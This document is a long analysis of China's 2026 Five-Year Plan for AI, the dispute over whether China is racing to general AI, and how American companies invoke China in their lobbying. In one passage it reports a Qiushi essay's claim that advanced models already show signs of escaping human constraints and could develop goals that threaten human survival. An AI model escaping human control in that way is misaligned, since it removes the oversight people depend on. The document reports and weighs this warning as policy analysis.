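The data chapter is unusually specific about what AI developers need. Officials are to build high-quality datasets for energy, transport, manufacturing, education, health care and finance. They must also register property rights in data, create a national data market, and write rules for using data in AI training.

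The section on adoption mostly repeats AI+ in more detail. AI is to help run power grids, forecast output from wind and solar farms, breed crops and assist diagnosis in local clinics, where specialists are scarce. Robots are to fill jobs that lack workers. The section is more cautious about government offices, where it calls for language models to be introduced in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner".

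To address risk, the plan's AI chapters call for a system that manages AI through its "full lifecycle", with security monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Developers already register certain algorithms with the government, and the plan would strengthen registration and security assessments. It would also introduce rules on how developers, operators and users share liability. The chapters list data misuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as specific abuses, but contain no warning that people could lose control of AI.

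The plan also endorses a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in 2025. Xinhua reported that the organization was launched in Shanghai in July 2026, just before that year's World AI Conference. At the opening, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and said China would bring its AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. These offers are small compared with the cost of a large data centre, but most poorer countries can't build frontier models, and a government that needs storm warnings may value them more than access to the best chatbot.

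### General AI and *tongyong rengong zhineng*

The plan's main reference to general AI is half a sentence. The plan encourages work on agents, robots and models that combine text with images and sound, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". It sets no date, budget or measure of success for this exploration.

The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, also appeared once in the 2017 plan. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology who co-edited the forum, translates it as "general-purpose" AI. *Tongyong* describes something with many uses, while American definitions of AGI usually compare the system with a human mind.

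A single model that could translate contracts, plan deliveries and read X-rays, but did each job worse than an expert, would be general-purpose but not AGI in the American sense. The distinction is less firm in practice, because Chinese researchers use the same term for AGI. Costigan mentions that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has publicly said he hopes to create AGI. Triolo, writing in the same forum, translated the phrase as "artificial general intelligence" without comment.

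So it is unclear from the words alone what the drafters meant, though where the words appear helps somewhat. Costigan points out that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, did not mention general AI. She concludes that officials consider it a worthwhile long-term pursuit for researchers but don't want to stake the country's future on it.

A second reference, a call for a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", is easy to miss because it appears in a list of brain science projects. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), by staff of the commission that advises Congress on China, describes brain-inspired AI as one of several approaches that Chinese leaders are supporting at once. The staff think the leaders are deliberately hedging, because a method that needs fewer chips would be very valuable if American controls keep China short of them. Analysts disagree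 about how much these passages reveal about China's real priorities.

### From an innovation centre to strategic advantage

Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan and six in the one from 2021. The increase is too large to be an accident, but policy changed less than the counts suggest. When the 2021 plan came out, ChatGPT had not yet made AI a household subject, but the government already had a large AI programme. The new plan also has a box on AI+ with six headings that each contain the term, so those headings alone could match the 2021 total.

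Despite these mentions, the AI chapters do not repeat the 2017 goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, though they do not cancel it either. The omission is notable because the new plan runs to the end of 2030, the goal's deadline.

The nearest replacement is an instruction to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". This aim is competitive but narrower, since one country could have the best AI-equipped factories while another had the best models. For science and technology in general, the goal is for China to have "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields". "Co-leading" makes explicit that China could meet its goal alongside another country, which was uncertain in the 2017 wording.

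The plan uses its strongest language for chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, where it promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs". AI is not on that list. It appears in the next section, with quantum technology and biotechnology, as a frontier where China should deploy its research strategically. This is probably because the first list covers goods that a foreign government could refuse to sell to China. AI depends on two of them, chips and basic software, so a breakthrough in either would also help Chinese AI.

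None of the plan's twenty headline indicators measures AI. The closest is the core digital industries' share of the economy, which should rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030, a figure officials treat as a forecast rather than a binding target. Claims of leadership still appear in narrower documents. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a follow-up to AI+ translated by CSET, includes the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem and plans to select 1,000 model companies.

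### Money, incentives and early compliance

The government can steer the industry without giving companies orders. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, describes in DigiChina's forum how subsidies and purchasing rules make it cheapest for companies to follow the state's aims.

The Ministry of Finance has proposed that agencies take 20% off the price of domestic products when comparing bids. If a Chinese server cost 115,000 yuan and a foreign one of the same quality cost 100,000, the agency would treat the Chinese bid as 92,000 and choose it, but would still pay the full 115,000. On price alone, a Chinese supplier could win with a bid almost 25% higher than its rival's.

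Power subsidies work similarly. They have reportedly cut electricity costs by as much as half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. At half price, a chip that needs twice as much electricity for the same calculation costs no more to power, so the subsidy can hide a serious technical weakness from the buyer.

Banks also finance technology companies. Triolo reports that in March 2026 some large Chinese banks were aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30%, and that loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. These figures cover all kinds of technology, so quoting them as AI spending would repeat the mistake Americans made with the guidance funds. Several chip designers and model developers have also raised money on the stock exchanges in Shanghai and Hong Kong.

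Lending probably appeals to Beijing partly because tax money is short. USCC notes that the government's main budget revenue fell in 2025, the first drop outside the pandemic in over thirty years.

Companies have good reasons to act before the government orders them to. The developer Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final, because agencies with large contracts had in practice begun to expect this. Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips and serves more than 400 clients from clusters of Chinese chips. A company that waits may lose contracts and subsidized electricity to a rival. A sudden change in policy could also hurt it. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, notes that China's earlier crackdown on technology companies frightened investors.

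Sun writes that the state isn't telling companies which chips to use, but this may not always be true. According to press reports cited by USCC staff, Chinese authorities tried to get DeepSeek to train its R2 model on domestic chips after it had trained R1 on Nvidia's. DeepSeek reportedly then had trouble with unstable performance, slow connections between Huawei's chips and limitations in Huawei's software. If the reports are right, officials sometimes press a company directly, and complying can delay its work by months. Sun's larger worry applies here too, since subsidies that favour one kind of hardware will steer many companies into the same mistake if the hardware turns out to be poor.

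### Explanations for the restrained tone

Readers disagree about whether the plan is restrained. Caixin found its tone on AI "remarkably subdued" given the success of Chinese developers, while Triolo saw a "sharper, more security-driven" agenda than in 2021. They probably noticed different things, because the drafters wrote a great deal about using AI and depending less on foreigners but very little about having the best models or coming first.

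The plan gives most of its detail to practical uses of AI, such as making factories more productive and diagnosis cheaper. The best-supported explanation is China's domestic economy. According to the plan, "effective demand is sluggish" and jobs, incomes and local government finances are under pressure. The growth target for 2026, 4.5% to 5%, is the lowest since 1991, and the population is ageing. A government with these problems has more use for such applications than for a model that tops an international ranking.

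Fear of unemployment may add to the caution. An automated summary on Caixin's website attributes the tone partly to the risk that AI will take jobs from graduates, 42% of whom studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The AI+ document partly supports this, since it tells officials to assess employment risks and steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. But it also tells them to spread AI as widely as possible, so any worry about jobs has not led them to slow its adoption.

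Scarce chips explain other parts of the plan better than they explain the missing leadership goal. Schaefer argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip research, which is now an engineering problem, but can do a lot to reduce waste in data centres. The shared computing network and the interest in several routes to general AI both make sense for a country that can't buy all the chips it wants. But the State Council announced the leadership goal in 2017 even though it listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses. Chinese companies could still buy those chips abroad then, so scarcity may still help explain why the goal is now missing.

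The third possibility is that officials learned from the reaction to Made in China 2025 to keep quiet. That industrial plan, issued in 2015, named ten industries and set a target for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and basic materials by 2025. Foreign companies took this to mean China planned to replace them. In 2018 the Trump administration cited the plan in its trade investigation of China and imposed tariffs aimed at industries the plan had promoted. Chinese state media largely stopped using the name that summer, and in March 2019 Premier Li Keqiang left it out of the government's annual work report.

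Beijing dropped the name but kept the policy. The 2026 plan still promotes chips, machine tools, robots, aircraft and advanced ships, most of which were on the 2015 list. This precedent should make foreign readers cautious about treating the missing AI goal as a change in policy.

There is less evidence, though, that the backlash explains the tone of the 2026 plan. The drafters have not publicly given it as a reason. Xi was still calling for China to take the high ground in AI in October 2018, after the tariffs had begun. And officials who wanted to reassure foreigners would be unlikely to write that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats", or to drop the earlier plan's statement that the era was one of "peace and development". The drafters may still have learned from the backlash to avoid promising a particular rank or market share.

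The type of document may be a simpler explanation for some of the vagueness. Triolo observes that Five-Year Plans have become high-level guidance, with little of the detailed planning their name suggests. A goal for AI alone might belong in a separate document, as it did in 2017.

### The *Qiushi* essay on an intelligence explosion

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay with a warning that goes far beyond anything in the plan's AI chapters. According to the essay, signed Qing Yuan, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The phrase usually refers to AI improving itself, or building better successors, faster and faster. The Chinese words, *zhineng baofa*, can also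 mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, so some readers may have taken the warning less literally.

The warning is one sentence in a long essay about international governance. It follows passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest is familiar criticism of unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive groups. The essay also says, citing World Bank figures, that a few developed countries have 87% of the world's large models. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in China Daily that China alone has released 40% of them, unless the two counts use different definitions of a large model or China is counted as a developed country.

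Chinese officials had taken a different position in September, when the foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, noted that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, did not mention human extinction in an essay that month. Chen worried most about cognitive warfare, followed by cyberattacks that steal personal information.

But the idea was not new in China. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same dangers. In February the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, had interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng doubted that today's method of training models on human feedback would work for superintelligence, and said it was better to slow down slightly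 and get safety right. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), was subtitled "Better slow than sorry". Zeng's advice was bolder than anything in *Qiushi*, but it was the view of one scientist.

The November essay is important because of the journal's standing. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. An official who wants to raise the subject can now cite the Party's theory journal instead of an American company. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the sentence word for word on November 27, so it was not a slip that the editors later regretted.

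The essay may still express the journal's own view and not a change in policy. The author did not call for a slowdown, asked governments to leave industry room to experiment, and proposed no change to the AI+ targets. Three days after the essay appeared, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and then told reporters that the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, and no public evidence connects the essay to the talks.

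The practical advice is much milder than the warning. Because rival governments distrust one another, the essay recommends that they start with less sensitive subjects, such as weather alerts, public health and disaster relief, and leave the harder ones until they have built some trust.

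## The dispute over whether China is racing to general AI

The *Qiushi* essay warned of an intelligence explosion but did not say whether China was trying to bring one about. Some American officials are sure that it is. They claim that the Chinese state is trying to reach general AI or superintelligence before the United States does. This is narrower than the claim that China wants to be strong in AI, which nobody disputes.

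For China to be racing to general AI, its leaders would have to want general AI itself, as well as better factories and hospitals. They would have to be hurrying because they thought the United States might get there first. And the government would have to be backing the effort, since a company in Hangzhou can set out to build general AI without that being national policy, just as OpenAI did in San Francisco.

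American policy depends heavily on whether China is racing to build general AI. If it is, an American slowdown might let China take the lead, but if it isn't, an American crash programme could lead it to start racing.

### The call for a new Manhattan Project

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. The report made 32 recommendations, and this one came first among the ten that the commissioners considered most important. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

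Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give the goods they needed a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence purchasing. A chip maker with a DX order must fill it before its other orders.

Most of the report's evidence concerned China's AI and technology programmes more broadly, rather than a race to general AI. In the relevant chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC argued that whichever country led in technologies with first-mover advantages would tip the balance of power. It found that China was advancing rapidly in AI but with "mixed success", and that the United States was ahead in models, total computing power and advanced chips. It described Chinese military work on drones, data processing, decision-making and "cognitive warfare".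 It also traced China's state technology programmes back to Project 596, which produced the country's first atomic bomb in 1964.

None of the key findings is about a Chinese effort to build AGI. The term appears only a few times in nearly 800 pages, always in connection with the proposed American programme. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

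The commission's definition of AGI was also unclear. It covered systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched humans would meet the first standard but not the second. Congress would not have known when the programme had succeeded, or what China would have to build to count as a competitor.

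Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, defended it on different grounds in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He had told his colleagues to "assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they had thought. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government.

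Neither argument depends on China racing. Kuiken proposed a kind of insurance, which could make sense even if nobody in Beijing had thought about AGI. But a publicly funded American race could also create the danger it was meant to insure against.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the companies that want AGI

Kuiken gave that interview two weeks after a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, had surprised much of the world. R1, released on January 20, 2025, works through a problem step by step before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests, and anyone could download it for free. A week after R1 came out, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called the release a "wake-up call", and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", the comparison Schmidt had used for the 2017 plan.

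R1 was good evidence that Chinese developers were closer to the Americans than many people had believed, but much weaker evidence about the Chinese state's aims. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and it gave its model away, which would be odd if the model were part of a secret state project. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang on the day of the release and Xi Jinping the following month. Those meetings suggest that officials took an interest in a success they had not planned.

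Randall Schriver, another commissioner, found the timing of R1 "really quite helpful" because the Trump administration was considering tighter export controls. The release could support that policy even if Beijing wasn't aiming for general AI, since a close competitor is a concern either way.

The companies' own goals are better evidence for a race. Liang has long said he wants to create AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI his company's primary objective in February 2025 (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). That September, he described superintelligence as the next step. The founders of Zhipu, a developer that came out of Tsinghua University, also say their aim is AGI.

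Zhipu has the clearest reported connection to the armed forces. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to it, saying it was helping to modernize China's military. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with one annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force and another on state support for AI developers. Still, a cyber unit can use today's models to look for software flaws even if no one planned to build AGI. Most of the military uses the commission listed in 2024 call for good specialized systems, so they don't depend on a plan to build AGI either.

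Chinese companies also depend on their government more than American ones do, so it matters that Beijing lets them pursue AGI. But Costigan says in DigiChina's forum that officials don't want to stake the country's future on AGI. If that is right, the companies' ambitions show only what Beijing tolerates, which may be quite different from its own goals.

### What a secret programme would look like

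The restrained language of China's published plans can't settle whether the country is racing to general AI, because a government that was racing might not admit it. The Five-Year Plan devotes half a sentence to general AI, but a classified plan could cover it at length.

Project 596, China's first atomic bomb project, is a useful precedent because the United States learned a good deal about it despite its secrecy. American satellites photographed the test site, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, announced more than two weeks before the explosion that a test might be coming. But American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, and China's used uranium. A secret AGI programme would probably also be only partly visible. Satellites could photograph its data centres and power lines, but the images would not show whether the machines inside were training one enormous model or running ordinary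 services such as shopping apps.

The commissioners receive classified briefings, so they may know more than they publish. According to Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, a classified annex contained the second recommendation in their 2025 report, which concerned the race in advanced technologies including AI. The annex might contain evidence of a Chinese AGI programme, but it might equally be about chip smuggling or stolen designs. The possibility of secret evidence is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it doesn't make a race more likely.

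### Chan's account of China's other races

In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan argued in detail that China is not racing to AGI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), he states that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He thinks that they want to use AI to improve many industries and services, and that China is competing mainly in efficiency, adoption and robotics.

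Efficiency means getting more out of each chip. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, which runs only part of the model for each piece of text and so needs less computing. Chinese developers also store the numbers inside a model less precisely, which makes it smaller and cheaper to run but can make it less accurate. American companies use these methods too, but Chan thinks they are more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity".

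Many Chinese companies try to win users by publishing their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run or adapt the models. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, downloads of Chinese models have overtaken those of American ones. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

In robotics, China can draw on its electronics and car factories. Unitree, a Chinese company, reported making more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. "Embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines, is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture fund, which is much more concrete than anything Beijing has published on general AI.

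Chan's spending figures also suggest that China is not racing to AGI. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. If the Chinese government expected the first country to reach AGI to win everything, it would probably not leave one of its largest AI companies with about a ninth of the average budget of these American rivals.

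The figures come from companies and would not include a secret state programme. Chinese developers have stayed close to the Americans despite the difference in spending. In September 2026 VandeHei put the gap at about half a year, the view of most experts he and his colleagues had talked to. Someone who believes China is racing could reasonably argue that its developers could not have got so close on so little money without trying very hard.

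Chan's argument also has a gap, because the efficiency race could lead to general AI as well. A developer that learns to do more with each chip can train a more capable model on the chips it has. Chan describes where Chinese companies are putting their effort, but that doesn't fully show what they or the government hope to achieve.

It is also uncertain whether China is winning the race for adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* found that surveys comparing AI use in the two countries have conflicting results, depending on who was surveyed and what was counted. This doesn't refute Chan, because a government can prioritize adoption and still do it badly.

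### Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rendall and Sheehan

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes the stronger claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

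The "fiction" in his title is the idea that China is racing to general AI, and he does not dismiss the technology itself. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he lists assumptions behind the strong version of the race story, including that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. He considers it plausible that AI will reach such a point. He could therefore accept much of what worries the commissioners about AGI and still reject Helberg's claim about China.

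His conclusion is mainly about who tells the story that China is racing to superintelligence, and the story could be true even if Americans promote it. But if Chinese leaders were trying to mobilize a whole country behind such a race, they would probably have to tell many of their own officials and engineers, so the shortage of Chinese sources is some evidence against the story.

Rendall and colleagues are more cautious, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China is obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to get there first, "at any rate in public". They also think the American government's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China suggests that it hasn't consistently been racing either.

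They also suggest that policymakers will tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. If this is true of Beijing, China may be holding back because its leaders don't believe superintelligence is possible. One dramatic result from an American laboratory might change their minds and quickly end that restraint.

Matt Sheehan has looked for signs of what China's leaders believe. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee issued a document calling for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan described it as the clearest indication yet that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leadership. Two years later he drew attention to the *Qiushi* essay.

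Both documents are consistent with a government that wants to keep AI under control, which would give it a reason not to rush. But they also suggest that some senior officials now take very powerful AI seriously, as a government would have to before deciding to race. Sheehan's evidence therefore makes it less likely that China is racing now, but easier to imagine that it will later.

### The commission's later reports

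The commission has not withdrawn its 2024 recommendation, but its later work has moved towards Chan's description of China. In 2025 it called for a large programme in quantum technology. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the commission warned about the power of whoever leads in "quantum (and artificial intelligence)". That passage mentions AI, the subject of the commission's top recommendation in 2024, only in parentheses.

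The main concern in *Two Loops*, a March 2026 USCC working paper, is that Chinese factories will generate industrial data that nobody else has. Open models take less compute to deploy, so Chinese companies can spread them through factories, collect data from the work and improve their systems. The paper warns that even successful controls on training compute might not prevent this. An official who thought only AGI mattered would have much less reason to worry about factory data.

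A commission report in August 2026 took the same idea further. According to a hostile article on the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), based on a Reuters story, the report argued that American companies had nearly used up the open internet as training material, while China was systematically collecting data from businesses and machines. Kuiken, who had defended a Manhattan Project for AGI eighteen months earlier, now called for a national data strategy and described it as "our most important recommendation".

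The annual report of November 2026 continued in this direction. According to Radio Free Asia (2026), it made 30 recommendations and dealt mainly with AI, chips and data security. The House committee's joint report that month also focused on the spread of Chinese models, and found that China distributes open models to make other countries depend on them.

The House committee also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Chan agrees that Chinese companies have copied from American models on a large scale, but thinks copying improves a model only up to a point and doesn't explain all their progress. To the extent that the committee is right, China is following closely rather than leading, since copying a rival's models helps a country keep up but is a poor way to get ahead.

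### Chip shortages as an explanation

In DigiChina's forum, Martin Chorzempa finds "striking similarities" between China's Five-Year Plan and the American Action Plan, and rejects the simple contrast between Americans racing to AGI and the Chinese patiently building useful products. Both plans present AI as crucial to strategic competition, aim to speed up its development and spread, and favour open models despite the safety risks. The largest difference he sees is that Washington mostly wants to remove obstacles, while Beijing wants the state to build what is missing.

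He thinks China is in a broad race for technological strength, in which general AI is a small part. This is probably the best description of the published plans. Someone could therefore accurately quote plenty of competitive language from the Chinese plan and still be wrong to conclude that China is racing to general AI.

Another view is that only a lack of chips keeps China from racing. Liang said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Charles Sun, in the same forum, thinks scarce compute made it rational for DeepSeek to give away its models and compete on efficiency. A researcher interviewed by Harvard Kennedy School thought American policy had slowed the leading Chinese laboratories, but also argued that spreading AI through the economy matters more than reaching AGI. Chan attributes China's approach both to shortages of compute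 and capital and to Beijing's priorities.

China does have a shortage of powerful AI chips. Nvidia had at least 90% of the country's AI chip market before 2023. Chinese chips had nearly 41% of it in 2025, but they are much less powerful. Chinese factories cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits, so they make repeated passes with older ones, which ruins more chips and makes the working ones more expensive.

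But the chip shortage cannot explain everything. The 2017 plan already concentrated on industry and public services, years before the chip controls. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20, and officials reportedly pressed DeepSeek, one of the country's best laboratories, to use Huawei's worse chips. These decisions would make little sense if the government thought AGI was a year or two away, but they could make sense if it expected a contest lasting ten or twenty years and wanted to free itself from American suppliers.

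On this evidence, a shortage of chips and a preference for practical uses both seem to limit China's pursuit of general AI, and the balance between them matters for American policy. If scarce chips are the main constraint, export controls are preventing a race and loosening them could start one. If Beijing mostly prefers practical uses, the controls are preventing much less, and they give Chinese leaders a reason to think the United States is racing against them.

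### Signs that would separate the readings

Under Jervis's test, evidence is useful when only one explanation fits it. New data centres and ambitious speeches fail this test because they fit more than one explanation. The signs below are more useful.

| Sign | What a state race would probably involve | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State pooling of compute | Officials reserve a large share of the best chips for one developer or one model | A national network is meant to send work to idle machines; the Five-Year Plan orders only feasibility studies for the largest clusters |
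| One national project | A budget, a leader and a deadline for general AI | None is public |
| Secrecy | Leading developers stop publishing their methods and weights | Many still publish both, but China has proposed limits on exporting frontier models |
| Use of foreign chips | Companies buy every useful chip they can get | Regulators have discouraged some purchases |
| Safety and political controls | Officials exempt the leading laboratories from rules that slow them down | The Five-Year Plan would strengthen registration and security assessments |

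China's pooling of computing power is the easiest of these to misread. Many small users could share the national network, although a headline about it suggests one giant machine. If officials began taking capacity from hospitals and factories to train a single model, that would be evidence of a race.

The lack of a national AGI project is more significant because China is already running a similar project for chips. Chan calls its drive for a self-sufficient chip industry "Manhattan Project-like". Huawei coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chip-printing machine, though commercial use is probably years away. Reporters learned of the prototype even though it was highly sensitive, so the absence of similar reports about an AGI project is modest evidence that there isn't a large one. But more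 and better domestic chips would remove the main obstacle to starting one.

The evidence on secrecy has changed most recently. USCC's bulletin of November 10, 2026 covers proposed Chinese rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models. The proposal fits poorly with the view that Beijing simply wants its models used everywhere, because governments don't usually restrict exports they are trying to promote. It could mean that officials have begun to see the best models as strategic assets. It could also be a bargaining tool, like China's controls on rare earth minerals. If the final rules banned publishing the weights of the best models, that would be the strongest public sign so far that Beijing had changed course.

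Public evidence as of December 2026 suggests that the Chinese state is not racing to general AI, though it is much weaker evidence about the next few years. If China's leaders decided to race, electricity would not hold them back, since the country added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, but a shortage of chips still would. On December 3, Kuiken and a fellow commissioner, Leland Miller, were still arguing that China could not make enough chips to meet demand. Officials would therefore have to choose who went without, and that would be hard to hide from the companies that lost their chips.

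## How American companies used China's goals in policy fights

Since 2017, American technology companies have warned their government about China's AI ambitions, usually while asking for public money, military contracts, lighter regulation or changes to chip export controls. They have used the same warning to argue for both tighter and looser controls.

*When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces this history. Its subtitle describes "technology actors" as "power brokers" in the AI race. One of the co-authors also wrote the Transformer article on how Silicon Valley sold Washington the idea of a race, and took much of it from the paper. The article's evidence is mostly public: newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress, companies' submissions to the government, and press reports on donations and appointments. It follows the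 argument from 2017 to 2026 and compares what people said about China with what they wanted.

This method is good for showing who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but it provides much weaker evidence of the argument's influence. Lobbyists normally make several arguments at once, and the article covers only disputes in which someone mentioned China, with no comparable disputes in which lobbyists left China out.

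### Requests for money and protection, 2017 to 2023

In the earliest example, from 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied "I've heard things", according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme (Kanchwala, 2026, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*). One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

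Futurism takes the official's remarks to mean that Altman made the story up, but the quoted words don't go that far. He may have heard a rumour and found it useful. The 2017 plan barely mentions general AI, so it would not have supported him. The pitch doesn't seem to have worked, and OpenAI later got its billions from Microsoft.

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Two years earlier he had been trying to win over the Chinese government, but he now called Chinese internet companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". He said that if the United States restricted uses of data such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

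The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, quotes Zuckerberg's notes, which a photographer captured at the hearing. Under "Break up FB?" he had prepared the answer that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies". The Federal Trade Commission still sued to break up the company in December 2020. Meta won in 2025, partly because the judge counted Chinese-owned TikTok as a competitor, but that finding was about the market, not national security.

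The argument became more organized when Congress considered new antitrust laws in 2021. A lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that the bills would endanger national security, and twelve former security officials signed a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations that technology companies funded or were linked to. The bills did not become law. President Biden had already rejected the reasoning that July, when he said in his order on competition that tolerating monopolies at home was no answer to foreign ones.

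China was an awkward example for these lobbyists because Chinese companies didn't have the regulatory freedom that American companies were asking for in order to keep up with them. At the time, Chinese regulators were taking antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent, and the government was expanding its data protection laws.

Military contractors made the argument too. In 2023, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Nobody had reliable totals for Chinese government spending to support this. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and that Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022. Wang's testimony can't explain that contract because it came a year later.

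### Safety rules and elections, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest models rather than the riskiest uses, and he did not give China as a reason.

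In March 2025, companies sent the Trump administration their ideas for the AI Action Plan. In a passage quoted by Abiri, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The date matches the one in China's 2017 plan, but OpenAI added the comparison with the United States, as Schmidt had done in 2017.

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. The proposals included building data centres faster, using more AI in government and loosening copyright limits on training data. China is more relevant to some of these than to others. New data centres would affect which models American companies could train, while federal purchases of ChatGPT would affect OpenAI's sales much more than they would affect China.

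The Action Plan, published that July, included faster construction and more government use of AI but did not address copyright. It closely matched OpenAI's requests, though the administration needed little persuading. Trump had revoked Biden's main AI order two months before OpenAI wrote to him. David Sacks justified that decision after the fact by pointing to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released the day Trump revoked the order.

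Congress debated a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without one. The House passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, kept campaigning, and its head said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In December 2025 Trump, again citing a race, gave the companies part of what they wanted by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

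They have also set up funds to influence elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two funds of its own, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere. The amounts show how much the donors cared about regulation, but not whether the argument about China persuaded voters or legislators.

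### Opposite requests about chips

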